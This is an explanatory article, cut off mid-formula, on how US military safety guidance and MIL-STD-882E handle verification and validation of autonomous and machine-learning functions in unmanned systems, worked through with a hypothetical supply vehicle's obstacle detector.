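# Safety verification and validation of autonomous functions in military unmanned systems

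## The missing guidance for testing autonomous functions

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon platform with no person aboard, together with its control station, communication links and software. Armed forces use such systems on land, at sea and in the air to dispose of explosives, clear minefields, watch an enemy, deliver supplies and carry weapons. In the simplest case, a person steers the machine by remote control. Increasingly, the machine also has autonomous functions, which are tasks, such as choosing a route or recognising a target, that the system decides and carries out without an operator's input at that moment. Safety verification and validation means showing that such a function is safe enough to use.

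In the United States, checking that autonomous military functions are safe is part of system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies hazards, reduces their risk and has a named authority accept the remaining risk. Its main military standard, MIL-STD-882, covers everything from fuzes to aircraft. Unmanned systems have also had their own safety guide since 2007. When military safety engineers began revising the guide in the 2010s, they noted that it contained nothing on how to test an autonomous function for safety. The new edition, published in 2021, still has no accepted method for testing functions that use artificial intelligence.

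### Checking a machine, and how far a person is involved

One example is a tracked ground vehicle that carries water and ammunition to a forward position. It has cameras, a machine gun, and software that picks the route, steers around obstacles and marks possible targets on an operator's screen.

Verification means checking the vehicle against its written specification. If the specification requires the vehicle to stop at least two metres short of any obstacle taller than 30 centimetres, engineers can drive it at obstacles and measure how far away it stops. Validation means checking that the vehicle does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The vehicle could pass every stopping test and still fail validation, because tall grass also counts as an obstacle and the vehicle would stop in a meadow in view of the enemy.

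The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) nearly swaps the meanings of verification and validation. It defines validation as finding out whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", while verification covers the user's description of the system as well as the specifications. Anyone comparing test reports from different offices has to check which sense each report uses.

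The same guide describes three degrees of human involvement. In semi-autonomous operation, with a human "in the loop", the operator can approve important decisions before the machine acts. The operator may give this approval before the mission starts, for example by clearing a set of targets. In supervised autonomous operation, with a human "on the loop", the machine acts without waiting for approval, but the operator can stop it. In autonomous operation, with the human "outside the loop", the machine completes the task without human intervention.

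These labels fit individual functions better than whole vehicles. The supply vehicle might steer around rocks unsupervised, follow a route that an operator can cancel, and fire only with an operator's approval. The Department of Defense states that no unmanned system is fully autonomous, though individual functions can be. It also notes that software can influence safety decisions even when it only supplies information. For example, if software marks a target incorrectly on a screen, an operator may rely on that mark and fire.

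### The 2007 guide

The first guide began as an order to the Navy to write common safety guidance for ground robots. *Safety of Unmanned Systems*, a 2008 briefing by Michael Demmick, dates the order to fiscal year 2005, but his *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (2015) puts it at around 2003. Demmick worked at the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity and later chaired the team that revised the guide. In October 2005 a Pentagon task force extended the work to air and sea systems. About 80 specialists from government, industry and universities worked on it in six groups over three workshops in 2006.

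The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) is built around 30 safety precepts. A precept is a general safety rule that each programme turns into specific requirements. It sets a goal and leaves the solution to the designers. There are three kinds of precept, based on who has to act on them.

Programmatic precepts apply to the office that manages the programme. One requires the office to assess the safety of reused and off-the-shelf components in the new system, however well they worked in the old one. The 2021 edition illustrates this with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. The rocket was running a software module from Ariane 4 that served no purpose in flight. The module tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, and the resulting error sent false data to the flight computer.

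Operational precepts apply to the people who use the system. One requires them to consider the system unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state, so nobody should approach the returning supply vehicle before confirming the condition of its gun.

Design precepts are written for engineers. One requires a system that unexpectedly loses its command link to move into a predetermined state. Demmick gave the example of an unmanned aircraft that receives an order to fire just as the link fails. It turns for home, as programmed, and on the way the link comes back. The precept requires the designers to have decided beforehand whether the aircraft should then carry out the order, but it leaves the choice to them.

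A separate study compared the 30 precepts with more than 115 existing policies, standards and instructions, and found that twelve appeared in no Department or service policy. The twelve included the rules that an operator or other authorised controller should be able to abort a mission and that firing a weapon should take two independent messages. The guide did not give the precepts the force of law. Many contain the word "shall", but a note under each table explains that the word reflects only the safety community's "level of concern". However, a Pentagon memorandum of July 2007 made the precepts a point of special interest in reviews of certain major programmes. Demmick's 2008 briefing included a plan to convert the guide into a military handbook that year, but in 2015 he still listed the 2007 document as the existing guidance.

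### Six critical gaps

By then the ground had shifted. Demmick named four reasons for a revision: technical progress on autonomy, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons, and a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. With money from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, a team from the Navy, Army and Air Force went through the 2007 guide and sorted its shortcomings into critical, substantial and administrative ones. Six counted as critical, and the list kept the same headings in Demmick (2016), in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, and in the slides of 2018:

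1. Diverging and missing definitions: the guide's definition of an unmanned system departed from policy, and it had no definition of such terms as "autonomous function" or "human control".
2. Authorised entity controls: the guide allowed an autonomous system to take over any function, with no rule keeping a human in the loop at any level.
3. Flexible autonomy: the guide offered no help with designs in which users switch autonomous behaviours on and off after the system has entered service.
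4. Fail-safe autonomy: the guide had too few precepts on machines that must detect and respond to anomalies themselves, a job that human operators do as a matter of course.
5. Verification and validation of autonomous functions: the guide lacked material on how to check them.
6. Artificial intelligence: the guide offered no way to analyse the safety of AI software, since its precepts assumed transitions that someone had programmed in advance.

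The fifth gap has been worded in two ways. In 2015 and 2016, Demmick described it as a lack of engineering guidance on methods "beyond existing software safety engineering levels of rigor". A level of rigor is the set of analyses and tests that MIL-STD-882 requires for a piece of software. He based this on the Defense Science Board's 2012 conclusion that the Pentagon's testers needed new skills in robotics, artificial intelligence and the engineering of autonomous systems.

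The other wording, a "lack of guidance for safety testing of autonomous functions", comes from *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex, 2018), slides that Robert Alex of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton presented on Demmick's behalf. The slides also give a different reason for the gap. Research had indicated that autonomous functions need new methods, and researchers were developing some, "such as trust based validation", a phrase the slides don't define. A footnote adds that the team should "perhaps" work with the science and technology community to develop the new methods further, and with G48, a committee on system safety, to change MIL-STD-882 to match.

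It is unclear which wording is older. The slides are filed in a conference archive under 2019, but their title page is dated 2018, and the table may be older still. Under the first gap, it lists rewriting the guide's first section "with best available definitions", a phrase that appears in Demmick's 2015 table but not in his 2016 table. The two versions are therefore not evidence that the team's thinking moved in either direction.

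Demmick and Alex describe different problems. As Demmick words it, programmes already have the levels of rigor but lack the further methods that an autonomous function needs. As Alex words it, testers lack instructions, and the methods will come from another laboratory. A committee of safety engineers can write instructions only for methods that already exist, so a lot depends on the footnote, which is qualified with "perhaps". Demmick had listed the same research and committee in 2015 and 2016, but as outside activities that might affect the revision. In 2016 he planned to bring academics and service laboratories into the working team. None of the slides names a person or office responsible for moving a method from research into the guide.

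### "Filled" in 2018, out of scope in 2021

Demmick and Fornoff (2018), in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, ticked the line "Filled critical gaps in AI, Autonomy, V&V", but their next slide listed all six gaps again under the remark "no meaningful safety guidance or policy in place". Fornoff (2018) repeated both statements at a fuze conference the same year, in a presentation also titled *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*.

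This looks like a contradiction, and it may simply be careless slide-making. More charitably, the team may by then have drafted at least one new precept for each gap and counted a gap as filled once it had a precept, while the remark on the next slide described the situation that had prompted the work. The team would then have had rules but not yet methods for showing that a system obeys them. This fits a third line in the same slides, where Demmick and Fornoff called techniques for reducing the risks of AI "at best immature" and gave verification and validation as the first example.

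The finished guide is dated August 2021. Two Pentagon officials signed it that November, and it became public on 25 January 2022. It contains 36 precepts (9 programmatic, 12 operational and 15 design), five example mishaps as starting points for a hazard analysis, and about 50 pages of tables explaining the precepts. It also links the precepts to the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

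The Department of Defense substantively addressed several of the six gaps. On human control, it separated command from control. A "control entity" may be software, but a "command entity" must be a human, who can revoke the software's authority at any time. Under the guide, the machine may never override a human request to take back control. Flexible autonomy has its own section and precept. For AI, the guide includes two ways to limit what a function can do: deterministic checkpoints and a learning mode that operators can switch off.

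The main text and the glossary define a safe state inconsistently. The main text describes it as one that poses "an acceptable level of risk" for the situation, so an armed weapon is safe in the middle of an engagement. The glossary defines it as one in which the system can do no harm to anyone or anything. A tester writing a pass mark for "verify a safe state" will get quite different tests from the two definitions.

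The wording also softened on its way to publication. The 2018 slides presented the precepts as rules that programmes "must" follow. In the published guide nearly every precept has become a "should", and a programme may depart from any of them if it documents the reasons and the proper authority accepts the added risk. Two of the changes bear directly on autonomous functions:

- The draft required programmes to make sure that someone had analysed non-deterministic software (software that can give different answers to the same situation) to determine how to use it safely. In the final version programmes should ensure that such software is "employed safely", and the mention of analysis has gone.
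- The draft would have walled off non-deterministic software from the rest of the system. The final version asks for partitioning of "safety significant software" and does not single out the non-deterministic kind.

The guide includes the new section the team had promised for the fifth gap. It mostly describes the problem, and describes it well. Suppose the supply vehicle recognises people with software that learned from images. Engineers can't verify this software in the ordinary way, because nobody specified what a person looks like. They can test it, but no finite number of tests is sure to bring out every possible outcome. If its outputs are probabilistic, they need even more tests to catch the rare bad ones, and the effort may become prohibitive as the possible outcomes multiply. If the vehicle keeps learning after the tests, its behaviour can change so that the results no longer apply.

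The Department of Defense put "an accepted V&V process for AI functionality" outside the scope of the guide, and noted that the precepts create no requirements for how to perform testing, verification or validation. The guide does help identify which functions will be hardest to verify, and offers ways to limit the damage when one of them goes wrong. One design precept holds that newly learned behaviour should not affect a safety function until someone has validated it. For the validation method, it refers to the existing levels of rigor, which the guide elsewhere describes as likely to become insufficient for autonomous functions.

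The Department of Defense was open about this. Its announcement, *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022), quotes Chris DeLuca, the Pentagon's director of specialty engineering, as saying that safety and test techniques "will need to advance". The Pentagon followed with a guidebook on testing in September 2025. But anyone who took the 2018 tick at face value would have expected much more from the 2021 guide than it contains.

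### One chart, two verdicts

Both the 2018 slides and the 2021 guide include a chart of how hard an autonomous function is to verify. The horizontal axis runs from simple automatic functions to ones that make complex decisions. The vertical axis shows the three degrees of human involvement, from human approval to no involvement. Any function of the supply vehicle can be placed on the chart, and an arrow towards the top right shows increasing difficulty. A few rows below the horizontal axis describe each class of function, and these changed between the two versions.

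| Class of function | Demmick and Fornoff, 2018 | Department of Defense, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Data processing: verifiable | Data processing: verifiable |
| Automated | Expert system: technically verifiable | Expert system: formally verifiable |
| Autonomy, behavioural | Machine learning: non-verifiable | Artificial intelligence: partially verifiable |
| Autonomy, cognitive | To be determined | To be determined |

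The guide gives no evidence for the change in machine learning's rating from "non-verifiable" to "partially verifiable" over three years, though such progress would matter to anyone trying to field a learned function. Its discussion of the chart cites no new verification technique or experiment, and it still includes the warning that a learned function may lack a specification to verify.

The example technology also changed, from machine learning to artificial intelligence. The guide's glossary includes planning, reasoning and problem solving in AI, and lists machine learning as only one subfield. Some AI software in this broad sense follows rules that people wrote, and engineers can verify at least part of it. "Partially verifiable" could therefore be true of AI as a whole even if nothing had changed for machine learning, so the new rating is not evidence of progress in checking learned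 functions. The editors most likely chose a broader label and a milder word because "non-verifiable" is awkward in a guide for programmes that must pass verification, though that motive is a guess.

The row on outputs raises a similar doubt. It described the outputs of machine learning as "probabilistic" in 2018 and those of AI as "chaotic" in 2021. A probabilistic function can give different answers to the same input. A chaotic function, in the mathematical sense, always gives the same answer to the same input but a very different one when the input changes slightly. A tester would look for the first property by repeating a scenario and for the second by varying it slightly. The text around the 2021 chart still discusses probabilistic software and never explains "chaotic".

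The claim about how fast the difficulty grows also became more cautious. Demmick and Fornoff reported an estimate that it rises exponentially with the degree of autonomy, because the number of possible states explodes and the software gets longer, but they gave no source or calculation. In the 2021 guide, the difficulty "may increase dramatically", which is vaguer and easier to defend.

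## Applying the existing safety standard to an autonomous function

The 2021 guide refers engineers to the existing levels of rigor for checking an autonomous function. These come from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which has a separate procedure for software. The procedure starts with a hazard and ends with a risk rating that a named authority must accept. The Air Force, which maintains the standard, issued an amended version in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The categories and ratings below are from the 2012 text.

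This section uses the supply vehicle as a test case and assumes that its software has been trained on labelled photographs to distinguish clear ground from obstacles, including people. The detector's output goes directly to the steering and brakes, and the vehicle drives among soldiers at a forward supply point.

### From hazard to severity

The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. A causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard. Here the hazard is the vehicle moving towards a person whom the detector has not reported, and the mishap is the vehicle hitting that person. One causal factor might be that the detector mistakes a soldier lying in tall grass for clear ground. Engineers record all three in a hazard tracking system that both the contractor and the government can read.

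They then rate the severity of the mishap in one of four categories. A "catastrophic" mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses from $1 million up to $10 million. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm. A loaded tracked vehicle can kill someone it runs over, so the mishap is catastrophic.

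For a hardware fault, engineers would now estimate the probability of the mishap and use a table to convert severity and probability into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The Department of Defense did not consider this sufficient for software. It described the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and said it could not be based on historical data. Fault trees, which trace a mishap back to combinations of causes, present the same difficulty. According to slides in the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) archive, analysts usually set the probability of a software failure to 1, as if the software always failed.

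The software procedure uses how much control the software has over the hardware instead of probability. This is a slightly odd fit for a learned detector, because its developers do measure how often it misses people in a set of test images. This miss rate is not used to choose the software's criticality. It can be used only later, as a test result, and it holds only for scenes like those in the test.

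### How much control the software has

The standard sorts software into five control categories. A matrix then combines the category with the severity to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work. The two columns that matter for a vehicle among troops are these:

| Control category | What the software does | Index, catastrophic | Index, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
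| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 |
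| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator's action | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 |

The standard's category names are easy to confuse with those in the 2021 guide. Under the guide, a semi-autonomous function gives a person the chance to approve important decisions before it acts, whereas under the standard it may act without approval as long as something independent has time to stop it. A function classed as supervised under the guide, with a person watching, can therefore fall into category 1 or 2 of the standard, depending on how much time the person has to stop it.

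If the vehicle is driving at 5 metres per second and a soldier steps out from behind a truck 6 metres ahead, the operator has 1.2 seconds, less the delay in the video link, to notice, react and stop it. Nobody could rely on an operator to do that, so the detector belongs in category 1. Because the severity is catastrophic, it receives index 1.

Suppose engineers add a laser scanner that works independently of the detector and cuts the drive when anything taller than 30 centimetres comes within stopping distance. The detector could then move to category 2, but its index would still be 1 because both categories have the same entry in the catastrophic column.

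### What the index demands

Each index comes with a set of level-of-rigor tasks and a risk level that the programme must record if it leaves those tasks unspecified or incomplete.

| Index | Analyses | Testing | Risk level if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
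| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not a safety function |

A low index number means that the function needs more analysis and testing. The index does not measure risk, and a function with a low number may turn out to be safe once engineers have done this work.

The standard describes each task in only a few words. According to slides hosted by NDIA, the table contains no details of the analyses or the evidence they should produce. The services' joint group of software safety authorities (JS-SSA) supplied these details in a separate guide, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). The standard also has a non-mandatory appendix of suggestions, such as independent code reviews and tests with out-of-range inputs.

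The procedure works as well for a learned detector as for any other software until engineers try to carry out the tasks. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, found no gaps in the steps for rating severity, assigning the control category and reading off the index. The results of these steps don't depend on how the developers built the function. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, similarly argue that autonomy does not undermine the existing processes of safety engineering in general, but that these processes need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

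### The tasks one by one

The tasks are meant to give enough confidence that a function "will perform as required", which they can do only if there is a requirement to compare the software with.

**Requirements analysis** works for the vehicle but not for the internal workings of the detector. From the vehicle's stopping distance, engineers can derive how far ahead and how quickly the detector must report a person. They can also specify what should happen if the camera image freezes, and trace each of these requirements back to the hazard. Ordinary software would also have requirements for its individual modules, and the analysis would check that these together satisfy the higher-level ones. The detector has no module requirements because it is trained on photographs, not programmed from a written description of what a person looks like. If it misses soldiers in tall grass, the cause may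 be a lack of such scenes in the training photographs, and reviewing the written requirements will not reveal this.

**Architecture analysis** works best because it examines how the system's parts fit together, and most of those parts are conventional. Engineers can check whether the laser scanner is independent of the detector, or whether both draw power from the same supply and would fail together. They can trace what the brakes do if the detector stops sending data. The standard's appendix lists redundancy, partitioning and independently developed versions of the same function among the designs to consider. Independently developed versions need care because two detectors trained on the same photographs may well miss the same soldier.

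**Design analysis** gives mixed results. Engineers can review the hand-written software around the network, such as the threshold above which the vehicle treats a detection as real. They can also review training choices, such as the type of network and the selection of photographs. With hand-written software, a reviewer can often predict from the design how it will behave in a particular situation. With the network, the reviewer can judge whether a training choice was sensible, but cannot predict whether the detector will recognise a soldier under a camouflage net.

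**Code analysis**, which is required only at index 1, fails because nobody can read a decision rule out of the network's millions of weights. The weights are numbers produced by training, and they contain what the detector has learned. The network runs on a fairly short program that multiplies and adds long lists of these numbers. The standard counts computer data as part of software, so the weights are clearly in scope.

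One of the usual methods at this level is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a hand-written rule such as "brake if an obstacle is close and the vehicle is moving", three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two in which a different condition is false each time. The network's code has hardly any decisions of this kind. A detector that recognises soldiers and one that does not can run on the same code and achieve the same coverage.

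Testing every possible input is also impractical. Nagy and Sivapragasam considered exhaustive testing theoretically possible for some learned functions and impossible for others, but judged that the computing time rules it out for almost any system, even a small one. A greyscale image of just 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256<sup>100</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>241</sup>.

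Engineers can still do **safety-specific testing** much as before, for example by laying dummies in the grass, smearing mud on the lens or feeding the detector a black image. It is harder to draw conclusions about scenes they didn't test. In a guidebook on testing systems with AI, the Department of Defense (2025) gave several reasons why testers struggle to generalise from particular tests, including sensitivity to small changes in the input, the opacity of some models, and a complex dependence on the training data. Frequent configuration changes make generalising harder still. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that safety problems are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world. The standard's task table does not address the statistical question of how many test runs would be enough.

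Test results also become outdated sooner for a neural network than for ordinary software. When programmers change one module of ordinary software, they can often work out which other parts the change could affect and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining can alter weights throughout a network, so a detector retrained to detect soldiers in grass may become worse at detecting them in snow, and the safe course is to repeat all the tests.

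If the vehicle goes on learning in service, the earlier validation no longer holds. The Department of Defense noted in the 2021 guide that when one machine in a family of identical machines keeps learning, its behaviour may become unique. Tests on one supply vehicle would then be weak evidence of how the next one in the column behaves. When the guide's learning mode is switched off, the vehicle may still work out new decision logic and store it for later evaluation, but it may not act on it. This keeps the test results valid, though it doesn't make the first round of testing any more conclusive.

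### When a task stays incomplete

If a programme doesn't specify or complete the tasks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as High. The programme manager then decides, in writing, whether to spend the money needed to carry out the tasks or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that the responsible authority can accept a High risk.

High is the top of the scale. In the hardware matrix, a catastrophic mishap is rated High if its probability is "occasional" or greater. The standard's appendix illustrates that threshold as one in a thousand over the chosen exposure, such as the life of one vehicle. A learned detector could be much safer than that and still be rated High, because the rating reflects missing evidence. That seems a reasonable default, since an authority that knows little about a function should not sign for it as if it were safe.

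However, the rule is written as if money can complete the tasks. No budget would make a meaningful code analysis of the learned detector possible, at least with the methods in common use, which rules out one of the manager's two options. The manager must then either accept a High risk or change the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam similarly concluded that the full set of tasks would likely be impossible for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe, which leaves "a considerable gap in software safety".

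A programme could also miss the gap, because the table requires "analysis of requirements, architecture, design, and code" but does not define when an analysis is complete. One programme could review the short piece of code that runs the network, measure its coverage and treat the analysis as complete. Another could decide that the analysis is incomplete as long as nobody understands the weights. For the same detector, only the first would avoid the automatic High rating. The appendix supports the stricter reading, since it advises that insufficient evidence "should be assessed as risk", but it is only guidance.

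Completing the tasks does not settle the rating either. As slides from an NDIA briefing on the procedure put it, the programme then uses the results to reassess the risk of the original hazard. The appendix offers example criteria for any defect that comes to light, and they depend on how many independent protections remain. Suppose the tests show that the detector misses soldiers lying down:

- If the defect can lead directly to a death, or no working interlock stands in the way, the risk is High.
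- If one independent interlock or human action remains, it is Serious.
- If two remain, it is Medium, and if three remain, Low.

The risk stays High, although the laser scanner would seem to reduce it to Serious. The scanner reacts only to objects taller than 30 centimetres, and a soldier lying flat may be lower than that, so the scanner may not count as protection against this defect.

Civilian agencies face the same choice. NASA's software handbook recommends that, until agency policy develops further, projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved risk controls and a documented safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the use is safe enough. Under that advice, completed tasks alone would not be enough to let the detector steer the vehicle among people.

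### Sufficient "for now"

The Department of Defense was more optimistic in its 2021 guide, where it judged that the rigor tasks, together with testing, verification and validation, suffice "for now". It expected the techniques behind the tasks to become insufficient for autonomous functions as programming languages evolve and software grows in volume and complexity. It warned that this could make it impossible to certify the software, and then the whole system. However, it began the same paragraph by stating that the tasks were sufficient "until recently", so the guide is inconsistent about whether they still are.

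The guide's reasons apply to a very large hand-written program, which may one day become too large for people to analyse, but not to the learned detector. The detector's program may be short and in a familiar language, and its main problem, the lack of a specification, already exists. The guide describes that problem a few pages earlier. Three months before the date on the guide, Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote that no guidance existed on how to analyse the safety of learned functions, and that this would prevent their certification. The claim that the tasks are sufficient "for now" is therefore believable for autonomous functions that follow written rules, but the tasks were already insufficient for a learned function with index 1 when the guide came out.

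The standard has no special provision for autonomous functions. A 2023 presentation at an NDIA conference noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. In the meantime, the Navy and the Army have each worked on their own solutions.

### Rigor tasks for machine learning

Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote their paper with a third Navy engineer, Loren Edwards, and with funding from the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, where Demmick had worked. They first suggest that if engineers can't complete the tasks for index 1, they should try to give the function a better index by making it less autonomous or its possible mishaps less severe.

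For a function that could cause a catastrophe and either controls hazardous hardware or supplies safety-critical information, the best available category is 3. That gives index 2, which does not require code analysis. This helps because code analysis is the task that fails most completely. But index 2 still requires analysis of the requirements and design, where the missing specification causes the most problems.

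Category 3 is also hard to reach. It requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition, and the laser scanner covers standing soldiers but may not cover those lying down. If the software issues commands, as the detector does, a "control entity" must also complete each one. The standard doesn't define that term, and the 2021 guide allows a control entity to be software. A programme might therefore argue that a second piece of software that approves each steering command meets this part of the definition, but the system would still need the redundant protection.

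Nagy and Sivapragasam made six recommendations for the functions that remain. The first is to score each function out of two, where a score of one or more means it needs special treatment. A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated images, and another if they built it from samples that cover only some of the conditions it will face in service. The obstacle detector gets at least one point, since no collection of photographs includes every soldier in every field.

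The second recommendation is to ask whether the function needs machine learning at all. Engineers might split the task and use conventional code for part of it, as the laser scanner does for tall obstacles. The third is to justify the function's autonomy. The programme has to document whether a person or conventional technology could check the output. If neither can, it has to set out the function's weaknesses, its expected success rate, where the training data came from and whether outsiders will review them.

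The other three recommendations belong to a more detailed analysis of the subsystem. One keeps the usual hazard table. Another adds questions about corrupted inputs. For example, if mud on the lens blurs the image, the questions are whether the detector needs blurred photographs in its training, whether the developers can find or create enough of them, and whether these will resemble images taken through a muddy lens. The last adds questions about how developers gather and organise the training data, including whether the data come from one source or several and whether they match what the vehicle's sensors will deliver.

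These questions direct the analysis to the training data, which hold much of what a specification would otherwise contain. An engineer who works through them is far more likely than one who reads the code to notice that the data include no photographs of soldiers in tall grass. However, the questions have no pass mark, so two safety offices could apply them to the same detector and reach opposite decisions. For example, one question is how much training data "is really enough", and the paper leaves it open.

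The trial was also undemanding. The team invented a programme in which two robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks, then walk to a single recipient and deliver hazardous packages at the same moment. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The team modelled the design on real Navy research but was still building the software at the time of publication. The robots were to recognise the recipient with an image network, much like the one in the supply vehicle. For the worked example, however, the team chose a simple statistical classifier that helps the mission planner choose a model. It has 17 inputs and five possible outputs, and the team chose it to keep attention on the method. The published example therefore leaves out the kind of function for which the existing tasks work worst.

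A year later, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) expanded the list into a level of rigor for AI with fourteen tasks spread over five stages. Each stage uses between four and nine of the tasks, and some tasks recur, bringing the total across the stages to 32. The first nine tasks go into an "AI Development Plan".

The plan is meant to be a contract data requirement, a document that the contractor has to deliver. This matters because MIL-STD-882E's general requirements apply whenever a contract invokes the standard, but each of its optional tasks binds a contractor only if the contract names it. A safety engineer who asks for records of the training data after the contract is signed may find that nobody has to provide them. This work was still in progress in 2022, when Nagy was leading a joint effort to create standards for the rigor that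 programmes should apply when they buy or develop systems with AI.

### The Army's adapted risk assessment

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command started instead with the mission and the people around the machine. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 set of slides by Mutuel, presents this approach. The slides describe the current safety requirements as "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems" and propose supplementing the standard's process with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

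The method has four steps. First, a team asks everyone with a stake in the mission what they could not afford to lose, and derives hazards from the answers. It then draws a model of who or what controls what, including people, software and machines. In the third step it looks for unsafe control actions, and in the fourth it works out how each of them could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the supply vehicle's brake command has an example of each:

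- The command is missing: a soldier lies ahead and the vehicle doesn't brake.
- The command itself causes the hazard: the vehicle brakes for a shadow, and the truck behind runs into it.
- The timing is wrong: the vehicle brakes, but too late.
- The duration is wrong: it releases the brake while the soldier is still in front of it.

None of these causes requires a fault, since the detector can run exactly as its developers built it and still miss the soldier. STPA routinely covers such cases, which are hard to analyse with methods that start from failed components. The fourth step also covers causes outside the software. For example, an instructor may have told the soldiers that the vehicle always stops, and they have got used to walking in front of it.

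STPA produces requirements and test cases, which help with part of the missing specification. For example, a team could derive the requirement that the detector must report a person lying down in vegetation early enough for the vehicle to stop, a case that might otherwise have been missed. But STPA doesn't examine the network's internal workings, so engineers still need other methods to find out whether the detector meets the requirement.

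Mutuel also proposed assessing the risks of the design and its use together, as a composite risk. The command that receives the system would monitor it in service and report back. Seven points in the life of a learned function need attention, from the first definition of the safety data to monitoring in service. Some have no counterpart in the standard's list of tasks. One is pruning, in which developers remove parts of a trained network, usually to make it small or fast enough for the onboard computer. A pruned detector may perform almost as well on average but miss rare cases that the original caught, which could include soldiers lying in grass. Another is independence between training and testing, because a detector will look better than it is if its developers test it on material it has learned from.

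Unlike the Navy's questions, this method has been used in a real acquisition effort. The safety office applied STPA to the Army's future vertical lift programme, a family of new aircraft and the drones they launch. According to Mutuel, the work uncovered missing interfaces and generated test cases that cut across disciplines. This is useful evidence that the method can find problems in a large military system, but weaker evidence about learned functions, because the published example concerns the structure of the mission and does not take a learned detector through to certification. The slides also give no count of the findings and no comparison with a conventional analysis. The Army cancelled the reconnaissance aircraft at the centre of the example in February 2024, though other elements remain in its inventory.

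The results also depend heavily on who takes part. The lessons the office recorded include the need for an experienced facilitator and for a single team with people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training. A small programme that buys a few ground vehicles may struggle to assemble such a team.

The office had started updating its binding regulation on software safety, AMCOM Regulation 385-17. The update is to cover several steps of the software process, including how to handle defect reports. Mutuel judged that multidisciplinary analyses such as STPA offer a way forward but are "not a complete solution".

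## Setting a safety target and working out how much testing it needs

MIL-STD-882E does not specify how many failure-free test runs a programme needs. The number depends on the failure rate the programme wants to rule out. It can be calculated from that rate with a short formula, and is often far larger than any test budget allows.

### From "safe enough" to a failure rate

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe several ways to express a target. A failure rate per hour suits equipment that actively controls something dangerous. A probability of failure on demand suits equipment that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. The probability of completing a mission without failure suits systems whose missions have a natural length. The supply vehicle makes separate trips,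 so a probability per trip fits it well.

MIL-STD-882E's one-in-a-thousand threshold for a High risk offers a starting point, if the programme applies it to the life of one vehicle. Suppose each vehicle makes 300 one-hour trips a year for ten years, or 3,000 in all. To stay below High, a vehicle's chance of running someone over must be less than 0.001 / 3,000, or about one in three million, per trip. A fleet of 100 such vehicles would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such accident in ten years. A target of one in a thousand per trip would allow about 300 accidents across the fleet over the same period.

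Civil aviation's best-known safety target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is about one chance in ten of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, but simple, conservative designs are better for guarding against the system's own faults.

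### The zero-failure formula

Suppose the vehicle fails on any given trip with probability p, whatever happened on earlier trips. The chance of one clean trip is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers want a clean record to be unlikely for a vehicle as bad as p or worse. For confidence C, they choose n so that such a vehicle would get through all n trips with a probability of at most 1 − C:

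(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 1 − C

They then take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient number of trips is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

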